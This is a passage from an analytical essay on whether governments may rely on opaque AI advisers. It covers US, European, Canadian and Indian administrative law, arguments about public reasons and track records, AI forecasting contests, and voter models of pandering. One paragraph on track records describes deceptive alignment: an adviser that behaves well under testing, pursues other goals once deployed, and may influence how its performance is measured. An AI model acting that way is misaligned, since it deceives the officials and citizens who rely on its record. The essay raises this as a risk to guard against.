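Coglianese and Lehr think that agencies can usually solve this problem by writing better contracts or by letting a judge see confidential material in private. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) want a more basic change. They argue that agencies treat the design of these systems as a purchasing matter, when it often involves policy decisions, which officials should make through policymaking procedures.

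### Comparing models with officials

The argument that judges need not see into officials' minds has two weaknesses. First, judges do without this insight partly because they have no alternative, since governments cannot operate without people. As Salem points out, governments can operate without AI. Second, officials swear an oath, and whistleblower protections and freedom-of-information laws encourage them to be honest about their reasons.

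*Machine Rulemaking* adds that people behave more reasonably when they know they may have to explain themselves, and that they have common sense. Officials who noticed that they were delaying only the claims of people called Daniel would realise that something was wrong, whereas the disability model would continue. This is a fair criticism of narrow models trained for one task, but less so of today's general-purpose models, which can easily recognise that such a pattern is suspicious. Officials also have biases, though a model trained on their past decisions may preserve them.

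The more important weakness is that judges can ignore officials' private thoughts because officials put their reasons in writing. In the whale case, Lamberth could compare the agency's written reasons with the evidence about whales, so he did not need to know what anybody there was thinking. The drug agency's file would contain reasons to trust the model but hardly any reasons concerning the drugs themselves. Coglianese and Lehr are probably right that courts would accept this, but these reasons would be of a different kind from those human officials normally give.

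### Which way the law leans

The law currently leans towards upholding these rules. Even *Machine Rulemaking* expects that an agency could probably pass the test if it provided enough information about how it designed, trained and tested its model. But the paper objects that the agency could do so without achieving the openness and rationality the test is meant to secure. Bell, a law professor at Rutgers University, is more doubtful, and expects the tension between AI and the principles of administrative law to restrain agencies' most ambitious uses of AI, at least for now.

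The Supreme Court has become less friendly to agencies since Coglianese and Lehr wrote. It ended *Chevron* deference in 2024 and ruled in June 2026 that Congress may not protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, interprets these rulings as an attempt to move power to institutions that the justices can understand. Justices with that aim might dislike a rule that the issuing agency cannot explain. But neither ruling changed the *State Farm* test, and Caputo notes that the Court still deferred to an agency's environmental analysis in 2025.

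The drug agency would probably win if it had documented its model thoroughly, published the test results, discussed the alternatives and replied to its critics. Failing to answer a good comment would put it in more danger than the model's opacity itself. But opacity makes that failure more likely, because an agency that does not understand its own finding will struggle to answer good comments.

### Checking a rule after it takes effect

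Courts judge a rule by the reasons an agency had when it issued the rule. *Machine Rulemaking* argues that this is the wrong time to look for a model's mistakes, which are much easier to spot later. Software engineers test their code before release but still keep somebody on call, because some faults always get through. The note proposes that agencies publish annual reports on the models behind their rules, including error rates and odd results. People could then sue over an agency's decision to keep using a model, as well as its original decision to adopt it.

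Congress could require this but seems unlikely to. Existing law offers weaker substitutes. Commenters could ask an agency to promise regular reports, and the agency would have to give a reason for refusing. Anyone affected can also petition an agency to repeal a rule and go to court if it declines, but judges review such refusals very leniently.

Later checks would suit the drug rule particularly well. The tests it requires could show within a few years whether the drugs harm children. The agency would then have either the first-order reason it lacked or grounds for repeal. Later checks would help the cattle minister far less, because a slaughter can't be undone.

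Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, find shortcomings in existing review both before and after an agency acts, and propose a check that operates while a system is in use. They would require agencies to set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide by hand, and to compare the results with the machine's. This would work for disability claims, where it could reveal that the model had started to make strange decisions. It would not reveal biases that the model had learned from officials, because the officials' own decisions would contain the same biases. The drug agency could not use the method so easily, because it made a single general rule and has no similar cases to sample.

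The Social Security Administration is already introducing automated tools for handling claims. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* warns that the design of such systems can decide many cases without the notice and comment that a rule requires. An agency could also change the outcomes later just by updating the software.

To remedy this, Caputo proposes what he calls a material-model-change trigger. It would apply when an update significantly altered the share of claims a system approves, the information that drives its decisions, or its treatment of different groups. The agency would then have to notify the public and explain the expected effects. If the update changed the standard the agency was actually applying, the agency would have to follow the ordinary procedure for amending a rule. Minor updates would need no such process.

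The trigger would matter less for the drug rule, because the agency has written the model's finding into the rule's text, which an update to the model would not change. But if a new version of the model no longer predicted any danger, manufacturers would have a strong argument for repeal.

Caputo would also require a "Model and System Dossier" whenever an agency relies on a new AI system to make rules or decide cases. The dossier would become part of the record that judges review. Officials would have to describe the training data, the test results, attempts to make the system fail, every later change and any secrecy the vendor insists on. They would also have to state whether the system only advises, whether the people supervising it ever overrule it, and which officials are responsible. More important systems would need fuller dossiers. Federal agencies recently reported 3,611 uses of AI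 and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

If an agency kept a proper dossier and passed an independent audit, judges would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. Caputo calls this deference to audit. Judges would have to check only that qualified people had examined the model, without needing to understand it themselves.

This addresses Haim's concern, in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that courts and legislatures lack the capacity to supervise agencies' algorithms. It also depends heavily on the auditors. Caputo suggests that units inside the agencies do the auditing, backed up by outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. He acknowledges that the outside bodies would need more technical staff.

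Under deference to audit, judges would normally have to accept second-order reasons, rather than merely being allowed to. Challengers could still win by finding a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed. But a manufacturer could not learn from the dossier what was wrong with its drug.

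## Legal limits on unexplained decisions outside the United States

American courts ask whether an agency has explained its rule well enough, and would probably accept a thorough account of how the agency tested its model. Some other democracies also restrict which models officials may rely on. France has one of the strictest such rules.

### The French ban

In 2018 the French parliament passed a data protection law that let officials make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Opponents challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws are constitutional. They argued that if an algorithm learned new rules on its own, officials could not know which rules they had applied.

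The Conseil constitutionnel (2018) upheld this part of the law because it came with safeguards. Officials must tell people that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, describe the algorithm's main features. If they cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, they may not rely on the algorithm alone. Anyone who appeals within the administration must get a new decision that does not rest only on the algorithm. Fully automated decisions may not use sensitive data, such as a person's health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

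The Council also held that an authority must control its algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. It therefore concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval cannot be the sole basis of an individual decision.

Read literally, this ban does not cover a model that engineers train once, test and then leave unchanged. But such a model must still meet the duty to explain, which many opaque models could not do. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, used almost the same wording about detailed and intelligible explanations. Its stated aim was to stop automatic decisions by systems that officials no longer control and cannot explain, such as deep learning.

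The French rule therefore concerns the model's workings, and the ban does not cover an official who considers the output and then makes a real decision. That official must still disclose the algorithm's part in the decision. According to the explanatory note to another Assemblée nationale amendment, this duty also covers decisions based only partly on an algorithm. The amendment sought to ensure that a forgotten notice would void only fully automated decisions.

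### European Union law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

Under European guidance, an authority cannot avoid this rule by having an official sign whatever the machine recommends. The official must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a campaign group's complaint about British immigration software, cites two relevant rulings. In one, a Dutch appeal court found that Uber's human review of workers suspected of fraud was no more than a symbolic act. In the other, *SCHUFA*, the EU's Court of Justice treated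 an agency's credit score as a decision in itself. Banks made the final choice about each loan, but a poor score led them to refuse in almost all cases.

The *SCHUFA* ruling could matter a great deal for AI advisers because the credit score was formally only advice. Sensible officials will follow a better adviser more often, which will make its advice look more like a decision in the Court's sense and could expose it to greater legal risk.

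In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice explained what people are entitled to know about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the Court held that the customer must therefore get an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

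This duty also concerns the model's workings, but an authority might be able to meet at least part of it without understanding them. Anyone who can run a credit model repeatedly with different inputs can find, for example, that an extra €200 of monthly income would have changed the decision. The customer would then know what to change, but not why income should count for so much.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lets people demand an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, even when a human makes the decision. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and it must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty mostly concerns the official's decision, so an official could perhaps satisfy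 it without knowing how the system reached its output. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the article's start date, but the EU has since moved to postpone the rules that define and govern high-risk systems, which may delay the article's practical effect.

### A refused licence

National laws add their own duties to give reasons. In *Case 2*, Zußner and Wang (2026) and lawyers from nine other legal systems consider an invented example in which Ms Tramp applies for a licence to sell newspapers and maps from a kiosk. An AI program gives a negative opinion, and the authority refuses the licence on the grounds that it would be "contrary to the public interest".

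Under Austrian law the refusal is unlawful because Ms Tramp cannot understand which factors counted against her, though she does not need to see the program's source code. A court would consider her application afresh and give its own reasons. The EU contributor reaches a similar conclusion about EU bodies. Their reasons need not cover every detail, but merely citing an AI's unintelligible opinion would not be enough. He doubts that Article 86 would help Ms Tramp, because a program for kiosk licences is probably not high-risk.

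In these two systems, the duty to give reasons applies to the official's decision, even when the official adopts the program's opinion. Dutch law adds a duty to disclose the data, choices and assumptions behind the decision. Without an adequate explanation, relying solely on the program's output would breach the duty to give proper reasons.

German law is stricter. It forbids fully automated decisions where officials have discretion, and Zußner and Wang's German contributors think the refusal breaks this rule, although the program supposedly only gave an opinion. If the law were more permissive, they write, the authority would have to find out which factors actually determined the result, and neither the source code nor a justification written by an official afterwards would be a substitute. If the program was too opaque for this, the court would forbid the authority to use it when deciding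 again. This would come close to a ban on unexplainable systems for discretionary decisions.

Discretion also mattered in an Estonian dispute over automated forestry decisions. The court accepted the system because it only checked whether notifications met the rules and passed problem cases to a person.

Italian courts have concentrated on access to the software. They have ordered authorities to release source code, and have ruled that a supplier's wish for confidentiality is irrelevant once the supplier provides software for official decisions. Seeing the source code would help Ms Tramp find an error in a set of written rules, but it would help much less with a large neural network, whose code reveals little about why it gave a particular answer.

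### Canada and India

Canada's leading case on how courts review officials' decisions is the Supreme Court's 2019 judgment in *Vavilov*, about an official's decision to cancel the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. Judges normally ask whether a decision was reasonable, and they begin with the reasons the official gave. These must form a coherent chain of analysis that fits the facts and the law. As in the United States, judges may not supply better reasons themselves. They expect more of officials when the consequences for the person are severe.

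Under this standard, an official does not have to explain how a model works, but cannot meet the duty just by adopting its output. An official who writes only "the model recommended it" has not addressed the person's circumstances. The standard is easier to meet where the law does not require reasons. Judges then have to decide from the record and the result whether the decision was reasonable.

India has a broader duty, which Agarwal describes in an essay on automated decisions. The Right to Information Act of 2005 requires every public authority to give affected people reasons for its administrative decisions. The Supreme Court of India has required these reasons to be "clear and explicit" and has said that a pretence of giving them is not enough. The reasons may be brief, but people must be able to challenge them on appeal.

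This duty also applies to the official's decision. In Agarwal's view, adopting an output without thinking would itself be unlawful, because officials with discretion must apply their own minds to a case. They would need additional reasons for following the system. Purely mechanical tasks, such as calculating a tax bill, would be exempt.

Agarwal also argues that the state may not use an opaque model when a more understandable one would work as well. Agarwal infers this from *Madhyamam Broadcasting*, in which the Supreme Court held that any restriction of the right to reasons must be proportionate. One condition of proportionality is that no equally effective alternative would restrict the right less. Agarwal cites research suggesting that understandable models need not be less accurate.

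That argument is much weaker against a superhuman adviser. If the cattle minister's system finds infected herds that no understandable model can find, there is no equally effective alternative. A court would then have to weigh the benefits of the advice against the harm of leaving farmers without reasons. Agarwal sets this question aside for lack of data.

The essay's preferred solution is to have the model write out its reasoning in steps, which Agarwal believes can reveal precisely how it reached its answer. But the written steps may not be what produced the answer. If so, they would be no better than the adviser's two-page memo about contaminated feed.

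### Explaining only disagreement

A duty to explain can also make officials more likely to follow a machine's advice. Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend action against migrants, such as preparing someone for removal from the country. Privacy International reports that caseworkers must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one.

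The training manuals disclosed under freedom-of-information law, as described in the complaint, largely confirm this. But "explain" may overstate what the tool requires. In the part of the tool used for removals, a caseworker who rejects a recommendation picks a reason from a menu, and adding a written explanation is optional. The Home Office redacted every menu option except "reason not listed" from the disclosed manuals. The caseworker must also update other databases so that the tool does not recommend the same person again. Accepting a recommendation requires no reason. Caseworkers have 20 days to reverse a rejection but only five to reverse an acceptance.

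The manuals give a sensible purpose for collecting these reasons, which is to find faults in the tool's rules and data. Defending the tool in a dispute over releasing documents, the Home Office said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptance. Staff who accept a recommendation must still enter the action in another system before anything happens. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, believed this account in its *Decision notice* (2024), but it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold information, not whether caseworkers reviewed recommendations properly.

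The tool applies rules that people wrote rather than machine learning, and the Home Office keeps some of the details secret so that migrants cannot use them to avoid enforcement. But officials could work the same way with an adviser that nobody understands, and the effects would probably be worse.

A caseworker with fifty recommendations to review can accept one without giving a reason, but needs to find an objection to reject it. With unexplainable advice, the caseworker cannot look for a mistake in the system's reasoning. If a rejection turns out badly, the file shows that the caseworker overruled the system and why, whereas after a bad acceptance the caseworker can say that the system recommended it. Caseworkers will therefore tend to accept the system's recommendation in doubtful cases.

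This arrangement also gives managers a distorted picture of the tool. They learn why staff rejected some recommendations, but not which accepted recommendations staff should have rejected. They may then take a high acceptance rate as evidence that the tool is accurate.

Asking users for reasons only when they disagree with a system is defensible. If the system is right more often than its users, careless rejections do harm, and having to give a reason discourages them. The American agencies that used SweetREX had a similar rule. But the Home Office could also discourage careless acceptances, for instance by asking users to justify a random sample of them.

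Another Home Office tool supplied the official's reasons as well. It helped caseworkers review, every three months, whether migrants on bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. It could recommend keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracker, but it could not recommend ending tracking and had no standard text for doing so. For a switch, it generated a statement that began with the "agreed principles for assessing harmfulness" and continued "I have decided it is proportionate".

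Caseworkers carried out 1,768 reviews between May 22 and August 14, 2023, when the Home Office says it was using the tool in every case. They ended tracking in 0.9% of those reviews. Privacy International considers this evidence that human review was superficial. The rate is suggestive, but nobody can tell how much the tool contributed without figures for reviews done without it. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool that August because there was too little evidence that it improved efficiency. The complaint cites a letter from May 2024 that still mentions an automated recommendation.

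### Individual decisions and national strategy

Most of these protections are for individuals affected by particular decisions. The French ban covers individual administrative decisions, the GDPR covers personal data, and Article 86 and the Indian statute give rights to the people a decision affects. A cabinet choosing between vaccinating the nation's cattle and slaughtering every herd within ten kilometres of an outbreak is not deciding about particular individuals. Under these rules, it could generally follow an AI adviser's recommendation without having to explain its decision.

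The duty to give reasons would apply once an official ordered a particular farmer to slaughter a herd. But the official could then say that the farm was inside the ten-kilometre zone, a clear reason that had nothing to do with AI and that the farmer could check on a map. The official would not normally have to explain why the government had chosen slaughter over vaccination, or ten kilometres rather than three, even if the government's only reason was that the AI adviser had recommended it.

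## Whether a track record can serve as a public reason

The cattle minister's only defense of her policy may be her adviser's record. Even where no court would require more, she has to tell farmers why they are losing their animals, and philosophers disagree about whether "the adviser has been right before" is an acceptable answer.

### What governments owe their citizens

The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. He thought those in power must justify their actions by "public reasons", which every citizen can follow. The usual example of a law that fails this requirement is one that rests on scripture, because citizens of other faiths have no reason to accept it. Advice whose reasoning nobody can follow seems to have a similar problem for anyone who doesn't already trust the adviser.

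The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas focused more on how laws are made. He thought legitimate law must come out of argument among free and equal citizens. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes Rawls's requirement as a test of a justification's content and Habermas's as a test of the process that produced the law. Rost argues that a superintelligent AI with governing powers would fail both tests, since citizens could not follow its reasoning and it would take no part in human debate.

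An AI that only advises is easier to reconcile with public justification than one that decides. If it recommends slaughtering cattle, Parliament can debate the proposal and vote it down, so the decision can still result from public argument even though the proposal did not. But the debate might be poor, because members could argue about how good the adviser is but hardly at all about whether the cattle should be killed.

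Rawls's test is also less strict than it sounds. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he let citizens rely on the uncontroversial conclusions of science, even though most citizens cannot follow the science either. But other scientists can, and some have tried to prove it wrong. Nobody has tested the adviser's argument about the two counties in this way. But independent experts could check the claim that the adviser is usually right, and everybody can understand what "eleven outbreaks out of twelve" means.

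*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) argues that governments must explain enough for reasonably competent citizens to work out whether those who govern them are doing so legitimately and have the right to do it. Lazar imagines a state that uses its power for good ends but whose citizens can never find out how it decides or who authorised it, and so cannot hold it to account, however good the results.

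Citizens need to know which rules officials applied, what data the model learned from, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and which people were responsible. They do not need a technical description of the model. The minister could tell them most of this, but Lazar also wants evidence that the system reached its answer for the right reasons, and the minister has none.

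He compares a government that relies on opaque systems to someone who follows a horoscope in everything and happens to do well. This person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The comparison is a little unfair to the minister, who has evidence from twelve outbreaks, while the horoscope reader is just lucky. Still, farmers who accept the slaughter because the adviser is usually right have not agreed with any reason for killing these particular cattle.

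Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that giving people reasons respects them as rational agents. They imagine an official who refuses someone a benefit and explains only how she was appointed and how carefully she avoids bias. All of this may be true, but the applicant still doesn't know why she refused. They think people who are told only how an algorithm works are in the same position.

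Sarid and Ben-Zvi also consider the reply that an algorithm's accuracy is a good second-order reason to rely on it. But an agency that follows an opaque prediction is acting on first-order reasons that it cannot pass on, unlike an agency that faces real uncertainty, and they think this makes the moral objection stronger.

They accept that the benefits of accurate predictions can outweigh this drawback. They worry more about the combined effect of governments accepting it in thousands of decisions. The sociologist Max Weber described modern history as disenchantment, in which people came to see the world as something they could understand. If agencies widely rely on opaque predictions, public life could become mysterious again, even if the benefits outweigh the drawback in each decision.

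### The case for relying on a record

People already rely on many things they do not understand. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of paracetamol, which people have taken for decades although scientists still do not fully know how it relieves pain. People trust medicines because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. They would lose that trust if they thought the regulator had no interest in their safety.

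Democracies also let central banks set interest rates using economic models that few voters could follow. As Rost explains, this works because legislators and their own economists can see whether inflation is on target, and can replace the bank's leaders if it is not.

People can also understand a system that they should not trust. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple algorithm that allocates kidneys fairly, except that it reduces the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Nobody should trust this algorithm, even though everybody could understand it. They conclude that people can trust a model they do not understand if it is reliable and justifiable. A model is justifiable, in their sense, if there are acceptable moral reasons for how its use distributes benefits and harms.

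The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority supports a similar conclusion. It holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Farmers who want to stop the disease have reason to follow whoever knows best how, and they need to judge only that adviser's record. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for AI, but it works only while people can still judge the results for themselves.

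Lazar replies that medicine is a special case. Trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients usually have good grounds for trusting their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Governments often lack all three advantages. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because an algorithm predicts another arrest, nobody will find out what the defendant would have done if released. Farmers also have a stronger claim to a reason than patients do, because they cannot refuse the slaughter the way a patient can refuse a pill.

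Lazar adds that if good results were enough, people would have no complaint against a wise and kindly dictator. This objection is weaker when the AI only gives advice, since voters can still remove the minister who took it.

### A place in the kidney queue

Babic and colleagues discuss a patient called Tom, whom an opaque model has placed low in the queue for a kidney. Suppose Tom asks why, and the hospital answers that the model has been right before. Whether this is a good answer depends on what the model has been right about.

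The model might predict how long each patient would live with a new kidney. This is a question of fact, and doctors can compare past predictions with how long the recipients lived. If the predictions were good, Tom has reason to believe he would probably gain fewer years than the patients ahead of him. He still cannot tell whether a mistake in his medical file lowered his prediction. Letting him appeal to a doctor who would check the file and reconsider the case would partly solve this.

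But the queue also depends on what the hospital wants to achieve. It could favour the patients who would gain the most years, those closest to death or those who have waited longest. No later outcome would show whether a model had chosen the right goal, so it cannot have a record of being right in 95% of cases. Researchers could measure how often its choices matched those of doctors or the public, but a match would not prove them right. Babic and colleagues point out that slavery would have been wrong even if everybody had supported it. They think that people should make these moral judgments themselves, at least for now.

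The hospital therefore cannot defend its priorities by citing the model's record. It can argue that kidneys should go where they will add the most years of life, and Tom can dispute this. He can also object to the results without knowing how the model works. In an extreme version of the example, the first fifty places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last fifty go to healthy Black patients in their twenties. Tom is Black and in 57th place, and evidence that the model is accurate would not address his complaint about this ranking.

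The cattle adviser's record is similarly limited. It shows that the adviser is good at locating disease, but the decision to slaughter herds also depends on how much the government cares about farmers' livelihoods, animals' lives and meat exports. The minister could rely on the record only for where the disease is by saying, "The adviser tells us that the disease has probably reached these herds, and I have decided that we should kill them to protect the rest of the country."

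She can do this only if the adviser forecasts what would happen under each option. A bare recommendation to slaughter contains a judgment about whose losses matter most, and she might adopt that judgment without noticing.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk proposes that governments justify a whole decision system in terms the public can understand, using standards set through politics. Parliament could, for example, decide in advance how many healthy herds it was willing to lose for every infected one the adviser found. Citizens could then compare the adviser's record with the standard their representatives had chosen.

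*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) is about whether people accept a decision as rightful. Abiri warns that even accurate decisions seem arbitrary if nobody can say why they were made, but accepts substitutes when individual decisions can't be explained, such as published principles, short letters in plain language and a chance to appeal. All of these would help Tom, but an appeal would help the farmers only if they could make it before the slaughter.

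### How much a record proves

Suppose an adviser has been right twenty times in a row. If its true failure rate were 14%, the chance of such a run would be 0.86^20, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make the run even less likely. A statistician could therefore say with 95% confidence that the adviser fails no more than about 14% of the time.

After *n* successes and no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. An adviser would need about 300 successes in a row to lower this limit to 1%. The cattle adviser has one failure in twelve outbreaks, so its true failure rate could be as high as 34%.

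These are upper limits, and the adviser probably fails less often. The minister may also be right to follow an adviser that fails fairly often if her vets fail more often. But in front of farmers, she could not dismiss a one-in-three chance of killing the wrong herds.

Governments rarely make the same large decision often enough for an adviser to build a long track record on it. A country might have a serious cattle epidemic every few years and a banking collapse once in a generation, so even a perfect adviser could not build up 300 cases. It could answer thousands of smaller questions instead, but people would then have to assume that its accuracy on small questions extends to large ones.

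The calculation also assumes that the next case resembles the past ones. A new disease or a software update that changed how the adviser works could make the old record irrelevant. Worse, an adviser might behave differently when the stakes are high. Rost describes the risk of "deceptive alignment", in which a model does what its makers want during testing and pursues other goals once it is in use. Such an adviser could have a perfect record until it faced a decision that affected those goals. A very capable system might also influence how people measure its performance.

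The minister could get better evidence by asking for many short-term predictions based on the same reasoning as the main advice. If the advice is based on the disease spreading through both counties, the adviser might be able to predict which farms will report sick animals over the next few days. Checking these predictions would test its assessment of the outbreak, but not its forecast of what would happen without a slaughter.

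### AI forecasters in 2026

Some of the best public evidence about AI systems' judgment comes from forecasting contests. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks people and AI systems to estimate the probability of future events and scores them once the outcome is known. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in its Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, recalls writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

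Metaculus also directly compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to be statistically significant. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws a similar conclusion from a different set of questions.

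A minister whose adviser had done this well could honestly say so in public, and anyone could look up the results. But these contests also show how hard it is to measure judgment precisely. In the spring contest, where bots answered 297 scored questions, the professionals led by 1.25 points. According to Metaculus, the 95% confidence interval ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37 points.

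The results also varied greatly between AI systems. In the summer contest, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question. Four of the professionals beat every individual bot. A minister therefore cannot cite one AI's success as a reason to trust another.

She should also be careful with percentages. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that being right 85% of the time means little unless one knows how hard the questions were, since anybody can predict that the sun will rise. Similarly, being right in eleven outbreaks out of twelve would mean little if the disease always started in the same two counties. The percentage needs to be compared with how other forecasters did on the same questions.

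Contest questions also tend to be short-term. According to Metaculus, the questions in the spring contest concerned events that would be settled between January and May 2026. Alexander asked an AI forecaster for the probability that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave 7%, another AI gave 8.8%, and an expert human forecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but nobody can score the answers until 2040.

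Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the Forecasting Research Institute's questions are too easy to answer from existing data. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the dispute, but it is right that governments often need help with new problems on which there is little data. The paper also notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, were almost identical to the prediction-market prices it had been shown. A system that did well by copying markets would be much less useful to a minister whose question had no prediction market.

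A good average can also hide mistakes on the questions that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes research on about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some very important areas.

For now, ministers would seldom have to rely on a record alone, because AI forecasters also give reasons. The one that Alexander tried explained why colds are so hard to prevent and cited 212 sources. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the reasoning of three AI forecasting systems alongside their predictions. The record has to serve as the whole justification only when people can't follow an adviser's real reasons.

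### Checking without understanding

In mathematics, people can confirm a result they do not understand without relying on anyone's track record. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows the rules of logic. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof checked in Lean.

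Anyone can run such a check, including people who could never follow the proof. It would not matter how often the AI had been wrong before. People need only trust the checking program and make sure the formal statement means what it is supposed to.

Researchers still want explanations. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video of an author explaining each paper submitted for 2027. Its committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Lean can show that a theorem is true but not that any author understands why, and other researchers need that understanding to build on the work. The understanding may come after the proof; Fortnow reports that researchers found simpler proofs of the October result within days.

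If mathematicians want explanations even for results they can check, it is reasonable for farmers to want one for advice that nobody can check. A program can check a proof because the proof starts from agreed axioms and ends with an exact statement. No program could confirm that the minister should slaughter the herds, because that decision depends on animal records that may be wrong, guesses about how the disease spreads and how farmers will react, and a judgment about what is worth protecting.

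A program could check part of the advice. If the adviser stated how fast it expected the disease to spread and what value it put on each herd, the program could confirm that slaughter was the cheapest option under those assumptions, even if the calculation was too long for the vets to follow. This would improve the debate in parliament, because farmers could dispute the assumptions. But the program could not establish how fast the disease was actually spreading. A second AI might offer an opinion, but the minister would then need a reason to trust that AI too.

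## Elected leaders, legislatures and voters

Few laws would stop a cabinet from following an AI adviser's recommendation to slaughter livestock rather than vaccinate them. Ministers would still have to face parliament and, eventually, an election. Voters need no legal grounds to remove a government, and they often have to vote before anyone knows whether its policy was right.

### Leaders who know more than voters

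In 2001 the political scientists Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts published a model of elected leaders who know more than their voters. A leader chooses between two policies, one of which voters think is probably better. Competent leaders have more reliable information than incompetent ones about which policy is better. Voters want to re-elect competent leaders but cannot see what a leader knows, so they judge by the policy the leader chose and, if the result is clear before the election, by the result.

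In this model, voters' first impressions are right more often than not, so competent leaders usually choose the popular policy. A leader who chooses the other one looks less competent, even if the leader has excellent evidence for it. Leaders may therefore pander, choosing the popular policy despite knowing the other would be better for voters.

Snyder (2011), in an article for Stanford's business school, gives the example of Earl Warren, who ran for re-election as governor of California in 1950, when fear of Communism was intense. Warren had denounced a plan to make the University of California's teachers sign loyalty oaths. Seven months later he proposed a law requiring every state employee to swear they were not a Communist. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably achieve little, but polls showed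 that the public wanted it.

Leaders have less reason to pander if voters will soon find out which policy was right, or if the election is not close. Canes-Wrone and Shotts later examined 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. According to Newswise, they found that presidents with approval ratings well above or below average were the most willing to take unpopular positions. A very popular president can risk losing some support, and a very unpopular one has little left to lose. Such leaders might also find it easiest to follow strange advice from an AI.

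In the model, a leader can also make the opposite mistake and choose an unpopular policy despite believing it is wrong. A leader who expects to lose may do this if voters are more likely to learn how the unpopular policy turned out than the popular one, because only a surprising success could win the leader the election. An AI adviser would not prevent this, since the leader would have a motive to ignore it when it recommended the popular policy.

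Good journalism usually makes pandering less tempting because it helps voters find out who was right. But Snyder describes a later model, by Shotts and Scott Ashworth, in which honest journalists who sometimes make mistakes can increase pandering. In that model, voters re-elect a leader who did the popular thing unless somebody proves it wrong, but re-elect one who did the unpopular thing only if somebody proves it right. A leader with a sound but unpopular policy may therefore fear that journalists will mistakenly condemn it. That fear would be especially reasonable if the policy rested on unexplainable advice. Journalists would ask human experts about the slaughter, and if the adviser had noticed something the experts had missed, they would say the advice was wrong.

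People may be less calculating than these theories assume. Woon (2014) tested pandering in a laboratory, with volunteers playing either voters or politicians. The voters rewarded pandering, as the theory predicts, but the politicians failed to take advantage of it. Real politicians may be better at this, since those who misjudge voters tend to lose their jobs.

### Why being watched can make officials conform

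Voters see what a minister does long before they see whether it worked. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, argues that seeing an expert's decisions is worse than seeing their consequences. Experts have a reason to decide well if others will see the consequences, but visible decisions can give them a reason to do whatever people expect a clever person to do.

This version of Prat's numerical example adds vets to make it concrete. A vet must say whether a suspicious herd is diseased, and half of such herds are. Half of all vets are good, but no vet knows which kind he or she is. Good vets always recognise the disease when it is present but can only guess about healthy herds, while bad vets guess about every herd.

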